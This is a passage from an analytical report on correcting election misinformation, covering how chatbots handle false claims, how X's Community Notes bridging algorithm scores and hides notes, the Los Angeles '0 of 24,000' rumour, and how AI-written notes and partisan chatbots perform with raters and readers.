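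Publishing a fact check does not always correct chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the content and claims.

The timing of a test can greatly affect its result. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its staff test claims in the month they spread, and that repeating a test weeks later will probably give different answers because models begin to cite new debunks. By that reasoning, tests on PolitiFact's archive will overstate how well a model handles live rumours. Even a one-month window is too long for election rumours, which can only affect the result before the polls close.

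Searching for current news created some of this risk. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of questions about false claims in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live search. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood almost doubled, to 35 per cent. If that share started at about 18 per cent, the share of correct debunks must also have risen, from about 51 to 65 per cent, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer.

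Users can improve their chances of getting an accurate answer a little by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that the second answer is usually better. A second look could reveal that five sources are copies of one post, but it can't find a statement the county hasn't written yet.

Researchers could measure the problem directly by asking a model with web search about new rumours every half hour from their first appearance and saving the pages that each search found. They would need to include rumours that later proved true. They could then give a newer model only the pages that existed at a given time, such as 2:30, but the rumours would have to begin after that model's training ended, so that its training data did not include the outcome.

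## Can agreement across the political divide select good corrections?

Corrections that win agreement across the political divide are mostly accurate, but many accurate corrections never win it, especially during elections. The main evidence comes from Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and about one note in ten meets that standard. In June 2026 a false rumour about vote counting in Los Angeles attracted 51 accurate notes, and X showed none of them.

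Twitter, now X, launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta introduced its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, users now decide which posts need more context, "instead of relying on third-party fact-checking organizations".

### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Community Notes uses a form of matrix factorisation, the method that Al Amin and colleagues used to find political camps. It predicts each rating by adding four terms:

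predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is, and the note intercept measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. Each rater and each note also has a factor, which is a position on a line. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The software finds the intercepts and factors that best fit all the ratings, without any data on which party a rater supports.

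Suppose a candidate posts the Maple Street rumour and volunteers write two notes about it. In one, they write that everyone in the queue voted and call the candidate a serial liar. In the other, they write only that the station ran low on ballots, a van brought more and everyone in the queue voted. On average, ninety of the candidate's opponents rate the insulting note 0.95 and ten supporters rate it 0.15. Both groups rate the plain note 0.70.

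Let the overall mean be 0.2 and the threshold for the note intercept 0.4. To keep the sums simple, every rater is equally generous (an intercept of 0), and opponents have a factor of +1 and supporters −1. The insulting note's intercept i and factor f must then satisfy:

- **Opponents**: 0.2 + i + f = 0.95
- **Supporters**: 0.2 + i − f = 0.15

The solution is i = 0.35 and f = 0.40. In the model, the note's political side accounts for much of its support, and the remainder is too small for the note to pass.

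| | Insulting note | Plain note |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Note factor | 0.40 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Bridging rule (intercept of at least 0.40) | Hidden | Shown |
| Old majority rule (84% positive) | Shown | Hidden |

The last row gives the rule Twitter used until the end of February 2022, as described in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). If all the ratings were either "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", the old rule would have made the opposite choice on both notes.

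In this simplified version, the number of raters on each side does not affect a note's intercept. If another 900 opponents gave the insulting note 0.95, its intercept would still be 0.35, so a large party cannot get a note shown by outvoting a small one. But either party can keep a note hidden. If every opponent rates a note "Helpful" and every supporter rates it "Not Helpful", its intercept is 0.30. At least a fifth of the supporters would have to rate it "Helpful" to raise that to 0.40. The formula also has no term for whether the note is true.

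### The current rules and the need for more ratings

The real thresholds are close to those in the example. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the main conditions as an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Other conditions include a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour and locks each note's status two weeks after it is written. In late 2025, X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

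The example also left out regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's numbers close to zero unless there are enough ratings to justify larger ones. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors. If either helpfulness or political appeal could explain a note's good ratings, the model therefore tends to choose political appeal. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on a note's intercept has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. For a note with k ratings:

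intercept = unpenalised intercept × k / (k + 8.97)

With ten ratings, the plain note's score falls from 0.50 to 0.26, and the note stays hidden. It needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Even a note that everybody rates "Helpful" needs nine, given the mean of 0.2. That is close to the practical minimum of ten that X's team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

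Mild approval can hide a note. Suppose the plain note has just appeared with 36 ratings, and the next person marks it "Somewhat Helpful". That rating is 0.3 above the mean, less than the 0.40 intercept the note needs to stay visible, so the intercept falls to 0.398 and the note disappears. Laprevotte points out that any favourable rating below the required level counts against a note.

### How many notes appear

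The share of notes that X shows has stayed near one in ten, although researchers calculate it differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, put it at 11.97 per cent of the notes that called a post misleading, up to March 2025. Laprevotte's figures for November 2025 to August 2026 are 91,670 of 857,256 notes, or 10.7 per cent. Meta published only about 6 per cent of notes in the early months of its version, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

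Most of the hidden notes have not been rejected. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, raters on different sides agreed that a note was unhelpful in only 2.81 per cent of cases, and 85.22 per cent of notes had no decision either way. X labels all of the undecided notes "Needs More Ratings", but some have too few ratings and others have plenty from people who disagree. Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of notes with this label had fewer than ten ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that failed only on their intercept, and calculated that a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. However, 44 per cent of the older notes in that third received no more usable ratings after their first day.

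Political division also matters, since notes about elections appear less often than other notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the two kinds in four countries, from a month before each election to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

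By contrast, X showed 39 per cent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. No party defends fake cryptocurrency giveaways, so raters are not divided along party lines over these notes. The contrast also appears when posts are grouped by account. X displayed a note on fewer than 0.1 per cent of the Kamala Harris campaign posts for which somebody had proposed one, and on 3 per cent or less of such posts by Elon Musk.

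These figures don't prove that X is hiding good notes about elections. People may write worse notes about politics, with more opinion and fewer facts, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the hidden notes were accurate. Their stronger point is that X decides how much disputed content goes uncorrected when it sets the thresholds and penalties, neither of which depends on a note's accuracy.

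They also tested whether the model's single line corresponds to politics. They estimated the politics of X users in 13 countries from the members of parliament those users followed, and compared the estimates with the factors of the notes on the users' posts. Given two users whose posts had attracted notes from opposite ends of the line, the estimates put the users in the right order about 81 per cent of the time on average. The match was best in Poland and worst in Israel. So the algorithm finds the main political divide in each country. This is why it can identify agreement across that divide, and also why it shows so few notes on the subjects that define it.

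Notes that do appear are often late. Between January and March 2025, half of them appeared more than 15 hours and 17 minutes after the original post. With that delay, a note on the 2:10 p.m. post about Maple Street would appear at 5:27 the next morning, long after the polls had closed.

### How notes disappear again

X can stop showing a note after displaying it, because new ratings keep changing the note's score. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes. X showed 43,782 of them and later stopped showing 30.2 per cent of those, so only 7 per cent of all the notes appeared and stayed up. The data run from late 2022 to mid-2024, so they don't cover X's more recent changes to the rules.

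After adjusting for other features of the post and its author, the odds that a note would disappear were about 18 per cent higher on political posts and 31 per cent lower on posts about science. Notes also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning authors.

Chuai and colleagues then looked at how people rated notes in the four hours before and after the notes appeared. They used each rater's history to separate those who usually agreed with the note's author from those who usually disagreed. Once a note appeared, ratings jumped by 17 per cent for notes that lasted and by 90 per cent for notes that later disappeared. Raters who usually agreed with the author became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less so. The second group provided only 8 per cent of the ratings in this period, but a bridging algorithm depends heavily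 on that group. When the researchers ran the scoring again without the group's later ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised or strategic rating than because of their quality. The test with ratings removed supports this only weakly, because removing critics raises a note's score whether they are right or wrong. Better evidence is that people who usually disagreed with the author were clearly negative about notes that cited high-quality sources, which would be strange if they were mainly objecting to poor evidence. Some notes may still have deserved to disappear, because the first few dozen raters may have missed a mistake that a larger audience noticed.

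Some of the negative ratings are organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a post in which an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting the claim reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked the 160,000 or more subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other similar requests by this channel or another one.

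### Partisan raters

Volunteers write and rate largely along political lines. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that 71 per cent of notes were on the same side of the political divide as their author, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The busiest 10 per cent of raters cast 61.5 per cent of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that the most active contributors choose their subjects selectively and are substantially more polarised than contributors in general.

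The algorithm is supposed to correct for all this, and Truong and colleagues tested how well it does. Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true helpfulness and a political slant, and generated about 1.8 million ratings. They then ran X's published code on these ratings and checked its choices against the helpfulness they had assigned.

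In a smaller trial without political camps, where every rater rated every note, the algorithm hid only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it hid more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes in every scenario, and over 80 per cent when some raters were much more generous than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those it published were unhelpful. Perhaps surprisingly, polarised raters reduced this error.

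A few saboteurs could do even more damage. Truong and colleagues added raters who voted down any note they recognised as helpful. X's code removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions, and this filter worked well while saboteurs were rare. But once they made up about 12 per cent of all raters, they began to determine the decisions, so the filter no longer removed them. From then on, only unhelpful notes were published.

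X is not in that state, because independent checks have found its notes mostly accurate. The simulations are more useful for showing which conditions are dangerous than for estimating X's real error rates. They mainly show that having too few ratings can keep good notes hidden even without partisanship, and that partisan behaviour can make the problem worse.

### Did bridging make raters less partisan?

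Bertani and colleagues (November 2026) suggest that the bridging algorithm may improve how its users behave. A party could win under majority rule by turning out in numbers, but bridging requires some opponents to agree, which gives volunteers a reason to write and rate in a less partisan way. Twitter told them about the change in a banner on the rating page.

The study compares the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, covering 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. After the change, notes and raters were less clearly divided into two groups on the model's line. The researchers also built a network of who rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably, and scored how neatly it split into two hostile camps, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect split). The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative relationships rose from 32 to 39 per cent, so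 contributors were criticising one another more, but less often along party lines.

The comparison cannot show that the algorithm caused these changes. No similar group of volunteers kept the old rule, and the number of raters doubled as the programme expanded. The researchers partly address this by repeating the analysis on people who took part in both periods, and the division still shrank. But in the later period those people were rating notes about different events, alongside many newcomers. The decline was gradual, which could mean volunteers slowly adapted to the new rule or something else was slowly changing.

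The results on quality are even less certain. Ten people judged each of 160 notes, half from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but with so few notes, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.155). The researchers also drew the notes at random, whether or not Twitter had shown them, so the test compares what people wrote in the two periods, not how well each rule selected notes.

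### A second divide

People can also disagree about a note for reasons that have little to do with left and right. Two Republicans, or two Democrats, may differ over whether to trust the public health agency a note cites. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by giving every rater and note a position on a second line. They held back 2 per cent of the ratings and measured how badly each version of the model predicted them. The typical error fell from 0.3085 with one line to 0.2899 with two. A third line reduced it only to 0.2892.

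The researchers interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine have the most extreme positions on the second. The second label is a reasonable guess, but nobody asked the raters how much they trusted institutions. To check that the second line didn't just reflect the notes' topics, the researchers learned raters' positions from eight other subjects and used them to predict ratings on COVID-19 and Ukraine. A second factor still improved the predictions, and by more than the first did. The test could not confirm that this factor was the line they call institutional trust.

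Disagreement on the second line is closely related to whether X publishes a note. Andreou and Sirivianos examined the notes that divided left and right least and had at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5 per cent of the fifth with the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7 per cent of the fifth with the most.

Adding a second line to X's model would not get these notes published under the present rule. Suppose half the raters in each party trust the county election office and rate a note about Maple Street 0.9, while the other half distrust it and rate the note 0.2. Each party's average is 0.55, so the one-line model gives the note an intercept of 0.35 and the note stays hidden. A two-line model attributes the disagreement to trust, but it also gives an intercept of 0.35. Andreou and Sirivianos likewise found that these notes had low intercepts in both models when fitted to the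 real data.

A second line could even hide more notes. If 80 per cent of raters in each party trusted the office, each party's average would be 0.76. The one-line model would then give an intercept of 0.56 and publish the note. A two-line model that required agreement between trusting and distrusting raters would still give 0.35 and keep the note hidden. X would have to decide whether a correction must satisfy people who distrust its source. This choice matters most for rumours about elections, where the best evidence usually comes from an election office.

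### "0 of 24,000"

The clearest failure so far concerned a claim that could be settled by checking official records. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) traces it to a one-minute delay in a data feed.

Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. Karen Bass, the incumbent, faced challengers including Nithya Raman, a democratic socialist, and Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative. On the night of 3 June the county released another batch of votes. The Associated Press's automated feed first added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including Bass and Raman. Sixty seconds later it added the votes for the group that included Pratt. Over the two updates Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521).

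A screenshot taken during that minute seemed to show that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. As he fell from second place to third over the following days, people shared the screenshot as proof of fraud. One post, which called the result "impossible" and said that doors needed "to be kicked in", had 4.6 million views. Representative Anna Paulina Luna repeated the claim, Elon Musk replied to and boosted accounts making it, and it eventually reached President Trump.

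Evidence against the claim was easy to find. The county published its results, and independent trackers had logged every update. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, reviewed the records and said, "The claim is false. Each candidate received votes in every update."

DiResta, who studies online manipulation, downloaded the public Community Notes data on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the rumour, citing sources such as the county's results page. Eight argued that it was true, and one of these put the odds against such a result at "1 in trillions". None of the 60 reached helpful status.

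X's own AI tools made early mistakes. One drafts notes that experienced volunteers can then edit. On a post with 2.9 million views, it produced a note that cited NBC News and Wikipedia and confirmed that there had been a batch in which Pratt "received no additional votes while others did". The tool had checked whether the screenshot was real, which it was, but not whether Pratt had really received no votes. Later versions of the note were accurate. Grok, X's chatbot, at first called the result anomalous, though it said the data might be incomplete, and it rejected the claim only after corrections had appeared online. Meanwhile, some volunteers wrote notes that simply cited Grok's agreement with the post.

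Nearly all of the accurate notes failed because raters disagreed, according to NoteTracker, a dashboard at Toronto Metropolitan University that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings. DiResta concludes that when a political faction badly wants to believe a claim, party-line disagreement can block a basic fact check. The formula allows this, since in the simplified model a note rated "Helpful" by everyone on one side and only one in ten on the other would have an intercept of 0.35.

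However, DiResta's counts don't show who rejected the notes, so the party-line explanation is likely but unproven. Distrust of election offices could have produced the same deadlock, and the two causes probably overlapped. X publishes the ratings, so a researcher could fit the model to them and test the party-line explanation.

One rumour also can't show how often this happens. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 7.4 per cent of notes about elections. If each of the 51 accurate notes had independently had the same chance of being published, about four would have appeared, and there would have been a 2 per cent chance of none appearing. The notes were not independent, since they made the same point about the same claim and probably reached many of the same raters. Even so, the Los Angeles rumour seems to have been harder to correct than most election claims, although the evidence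 was unusually clear.

### Are hidden notes the price of trust?

Defenders of bridging can accept all of this and still argue that publishing even a few unfair notes would do more harm than hiding many fair ones. A correction does little good if half its readers dismiss it as partisan. Bertani and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans, and a larger share of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. If X showed only notes that both sides had approved, people might learn that notes are worth reading whichever party they embarrass.

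The accuracy of the notes supports this argument. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines which found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate, even though the subject sharply divided the public. Displayed notes also seem to reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average.

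The evidence on trust is weaker. Miller and colleagues cite research in which users trusted notes more than simple warnings that a post was misleading. But those notes explained what was wrong and the warnings did not, so users may have trusted the notes because of the explanation. To test the defence properly, researchers would need to show everyone the same notes and tell only some people that both political sides had approved them.

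High accuracy also does not show how many good notes are missing. In classifier terms, the 97 per cent figure measures precision, while the Los Angeles case is a failure of recall. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74 per cent of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them to users. Missing notes can themselves do harm. Andreou and Sirivianos describe an experiment in which people who saw warnings on some false headlines became more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. If users come to expect notes on false posts, they may have taken the absence of one under the "0 of 24,000" posts as a sign that the claim was true.

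X could probably publish more notes without losing much quality. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a new note if it does at least as well on every measure as five notes X has already published. The measures are support, opposition and the number of raters on each side, including raters near the extremes. The result must also stay the same if the note receives an additional strongly negative rating. On past data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published.

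Laprevotte judged these additions using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, which avoids the bias of people choosing what to rate. They rated the additional notes helpful 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 per cent for notes that only X's rule published and 92.0 per cent for notes that both rules published. The ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, but they suggest that many hidden notes are about as good as some displayed ones. The new rule would make it harder for one hostile account to block a note, but it would also make it easier for five friendly accounts to get one published.

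It would do much less for a rumour like the one in Los Angeles. The additional notes had support from both sides, but most of them had too few ratings to pass X's threshold. The Los Angeles notes had enough ratings but lacked support from both sides. Lowering the threshold would not separate the Los Angeles notes from partisan ones either, because at 0.35 X would also publish the note that calls the Maple Street candidate a serial liar.

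For claims that a public record can settle, professional fact-checkers could supply what the ratings cannot. DiResta favours using them alongside Community Notes, as do Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, and the two methods already work together to some extent. In the United States, X showed 21.3 per cent of the notes that cited professional fact-checkers, well above the average for all notes. It showed 26.9 per cent of those by right-leaning authors and 17.6 per cent of those by left-leaning authors. Conservatives who cite fact-checkers are using a source that many on their own side distrust, which may help them write notes that both sides accept. They may also choose claims that are easier to correct. Only 3.5 per cent of all proposed notes cited a fact-checker.

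## Do AI-written corrections reach and persuade people on both sides?

AI programs now write about half of the Community Notes that X displays, and raters on both the left and the right have tended to prefer them to human notes. But most false election claims on X carry no note. Supporters of both parties who read an AI correction usually move towards its verdict, even when the verdict is wrong.

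### From request to note

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers' programs propose notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at the company, describe the process:

1. Users ask for a note with a request button, or show doubt in other ways, such as asking Grok whether a post is true.
2. X sorts these posts into four feeds by how much demand there is for a note. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000.
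3. The program takes a post from a feed, searches for sources and drafts a note with at least one link.
4. Volunteers rate the note, and the bridging algorithm decides whether X displays it, just as it does for a human's note.

A new program must pass tests on its latest 50 drafts. For example, at least 95 per cent of them must have working links. Its daily limit then depends on a score, which is the number of its notes that X displayed minus the number that raters found unhelpful, divided by the total. A score of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500.

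X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41 per cent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those that X displayed. Two versions of Grok search the web and X and write drafts, and several other models reject drafts that volunteers would probably not approve. Another model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings. This screening saves volunteers a lot of effort, since the program's notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings.

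The same design may steer the program away from divisive subjects. In the larger feeds, it first uses the outcomes of earlier posts to estimate whether a post will end up with a displayed note. If raters usually fail to agree on notes about election fraud, the program could learn to skip false posts on that subject. Miller and colleagues do not report whether it does.

A few accounts dominate AI note writing. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six leading accounts. Volunteers still decide which notes are shown, but the main program for correcting election rumours belongs to a company whose owner, according to DiResta, often amplifies them.

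### How the left and the right rate AI notes

The most careful comparison of AI and human notes is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, April 2026), a field study. Li and Bakker ran their own note writer on X for three months from November 2025. Grok searched for evidence, instructed to cover outlets from left to right. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The program wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker compared them using 108,169 ratings, grouping raters by the factor that X's model gives each one. The table shows the average share of each note's ratings that were "Helpful".

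| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Despite these ratings, X displayed only 13.1 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker think this was because the AI notes came later. Their program could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. They tested this explanation in three ways:

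- **Same raters**: they kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then ran X's scoring code again. AI notes had an average score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18.
- **Enough ratings**: among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9 per cent of the AI notes and 27.0 per cent of the human ones.
- **Similar timing**: among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X displayed 21.6 and 22.8 per cent.

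Late submission therefore seems to explain why X displayed fewer AI notes. But AI notes did not clearly do better than human ones after these adjustments, so their advantage in quality is probably small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they rated the two equally 71 per cent of the time and preferred the AI note in 54 per cent of the remaining comparisons.

The advantage was also smaller among committed partisans, whose agreement matters most to a bridging algorithm. Li and Bakker fitted a model that predicts each rating on a scale from 0 to 1. For a rater with factor f, which is negative on the left and positive on the right, the predicted advantage of an AI note is:

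advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

This gives 0.104 for a centrist, 0.100 for a rater at −0.5, and only 0.013 for one at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55, the model predicts that raters prefer human notes. The fitted curve is less certain at the extremes, but it suggests that AI notes appeal much more to the centre and moderate left than to the firm right.

Raters praised the AI notes for good sources more often than human notes, and less often called them argumentative or biased. Their most distinctive complaint about the AI notes was that no note was needed. On average, 37 per cent of critical ratings of AI notes gave this reason, compared with 26 per cent for human notes on the same posts. The program often took jokes or opinions literally.

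### Why AI notes do well overall

A much larger evaluation, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, has even more favourable results for AI writers. It covers all 423,915 notes written from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts wrote 7.4 per cent of these notes but 13.9 per cent of those that X displayed. X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. The gap was wider on politics, at 15.8 per cent for AI notes and 5.7 per cent for human ones.

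Much of this gap may come from the choice of posts. AI programs receive posts that users have already shown they want notes on, while people can write notes on anything. In Li and Bakker's study, where people and the program wrote about the same posts, X displayed 18.0 per cent of the human notes. That is twice the rate for human notes in general and the same as R Street's figure for AI.

R Street also found that 88.8 per cent of AI notes that received a verdict succeeded, compared with 68.5 per cent of human notes. This measure is a poor guide to divisive topics because it excludes notes on which raters deadlocked. About 22,500 AI notes had no verdict. R Street counts only 7,040 of those as short of ratings and attributes the rest to a filter that blocks notes with one-sided support, which would mean that political division blocked almost half of all AI notes.

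In the evaluation, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6 per cent of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4 per cent for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was only a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on ratings in which they called an AI note unnecessary. The same problem would arise with political jokes. If somebody posts "Maple Street is out of ballots, so democracy is cancelled, everyone go home", a program might respond by citing the county's delivery records.

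Even a note that X never displays can do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft by an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle. The draft said that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, when it was from that month. Raters never approved the note, so it did not appear on the original post, but contributors could see the draft and one of them copied it. Screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used the claim in a post that he later deleted.

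### Why election rumours are harder

DiResta built a note writer for rumours about the 2026 midterm elections. It looks for requests about American elections, gathers evidence and drafts notes, using several models that check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to the raters.

Finding the facts was harder than expected. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials may explain an incident in Facebook or X posts that the bot often can't read. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already made public. With a new rumour, there may be no published facts yet. On election day, officials are busy running the election, and some rumours turn out to be true, so somebody has to investigate before any program can write an accurate note.

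DiResta also found that raters may not pass a note even when its wording is accurate and neutral, as the "0 of 24,000" rumour in Los Angeles had already shown.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute has built a similar program, limited to American politics, and expects raters to give it a low score. He reports in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* that it declines most of the posts it receives, often because it finds a fact check on a related subject that doesn't address the exact claim. That caution is sensible, but it means the program will have little to offer on a rumour nobody has checked. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) likewise saw AI note writers as an aid to professional fact-checkers, not a replacement for them.

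These accounts and R Street's finding that AI does especially well on politics mostly concern different things, though they seem to conflict. R Street compared AI notes with human ones, and a display rate of 15.8 per cent still leaves 84 of every 100 political notes hidden. It also identified political notes by keywords, so the category includes much more than new rumours about American elections. An old video with a new caption would count if the note mentioned a politician, and few partisans will defend a wrong date once somebody finds the original video. The data end in March 2026, well before the height of the midterm campaign.

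DiResta's evidence, by contrast, covers the most relevant kind of rumour, but it comes from one bot and includes neither a success rate nor a comparison with human notes. A better test would have people and programs write notes on the same new election rumours at the same time, then count how many notes failed because they got too few ratings and how many failed because raters were split.

A broader count supports DiResta's concern. A NewsGuard study from October, reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), found that X had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of false claims about the midterms. By then, AI programs had been writing about half of all displayed notes for months.

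AI notes are also slow to appear. Half of the posts in X's largest feed are more than three hours old when they arrive. With that delay, the Maple Street post from 2:10 p.m. would reach the feed at about 5:15. In R Street's data, AI notes that reached a verdict typically took six hours, so even a note written at once would appear at about 11:15 p.m., after the polls had closed. A new program's note would probably appear even later, because a new program can use only the smallest feed, where half of the posts are more than ten hours old.

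Laprevotte cites older research in which X displayed no note on 91 per cent of the posts that had at least one proposed. Notes that did appear historically came after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement. If posts with and without a displayed note attracted similar attention, only about 2 per cent (0.09 × 0.20) of engagement with these posts happened once a note was visible. This share should be higher now, because the number of notes X displays each day has risen by 86 per cent since AI writers arrived. But the share would have to rise many times over before most readers of a false post saw a correction.

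### Meta's notes during the midterms

People write needless notes too. The 2026 midterms were the first national election since Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as being about American politics. Mantzarlis checked 5 per cent of its classifications by hand and agreed with 90 per cent of those.

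Some of the notes debunked claims by politicians, a change from when Meta forbade its fact-checkers to flag politicians' false posts. But many notes added opinions or unnecessary context rather than checking facts. All the notes had passed Meta's rating process, so raters' approval does not always mean that a note corrects anything.

The collection cannot show how many false political posts went without a note. Meta publishes only the notes that pass, and only for 24 hours, so outsiders can't count the rejected ones, which they can do on X.

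### Chatbots with a political side

Corrections can also come from a chatbot with an obvious political slant. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether people will accept a correction from a chatbot whose slant opposes their own politics. They built two versions of a chatbot on GPT-5.1 with web search. One took a left-leaning viewpoint and searched only left-leaning outlets, and the other did the same for the right. Both gave a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, followed by a short explanation with links.

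The 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots in random order, and in the second, 293 chose one. The headlines came from a set of 132, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party.

The table shows the average change in trust and the size of Cliff's delta, without its sign. Cliff's delta measures how much the ratings before and after differ. It compares every earlier rating with every later one, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the later rating is lower from the share in which it is higher. A value of 0 means no overall difference, and 1 or −1 means the two sets of ratings don't overlap.

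| Headline and verdict | Change, study 1 | Change, study 2 | Cliff's delta, studies 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 | 0.47, 0.54 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 | 0.37, 0.41 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 | 0.37, 0.42 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 | 0.19, 0.14 |

The chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. For false headlines, it had no detectable effect on how far trust fell. For true headlines in the first study, it mattered only when the headline was also politically distant from the reader. On seven-point scales of political leaning, each extra point of distance between reader and chatbot changed the gain in trust by:

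0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between reader and headline)

For a headline four points away, this is about −0.1. A chatbot three points further from the reader would therefore raise trust by about 0.3 less, which is noticeable but much smaller than the usual gain. It is less clear whether people resist corrections to falsehoods that suit their own side. He and colleagues report that they did in the second study, but the sign of the published coefficient seems to indicate the opposite.

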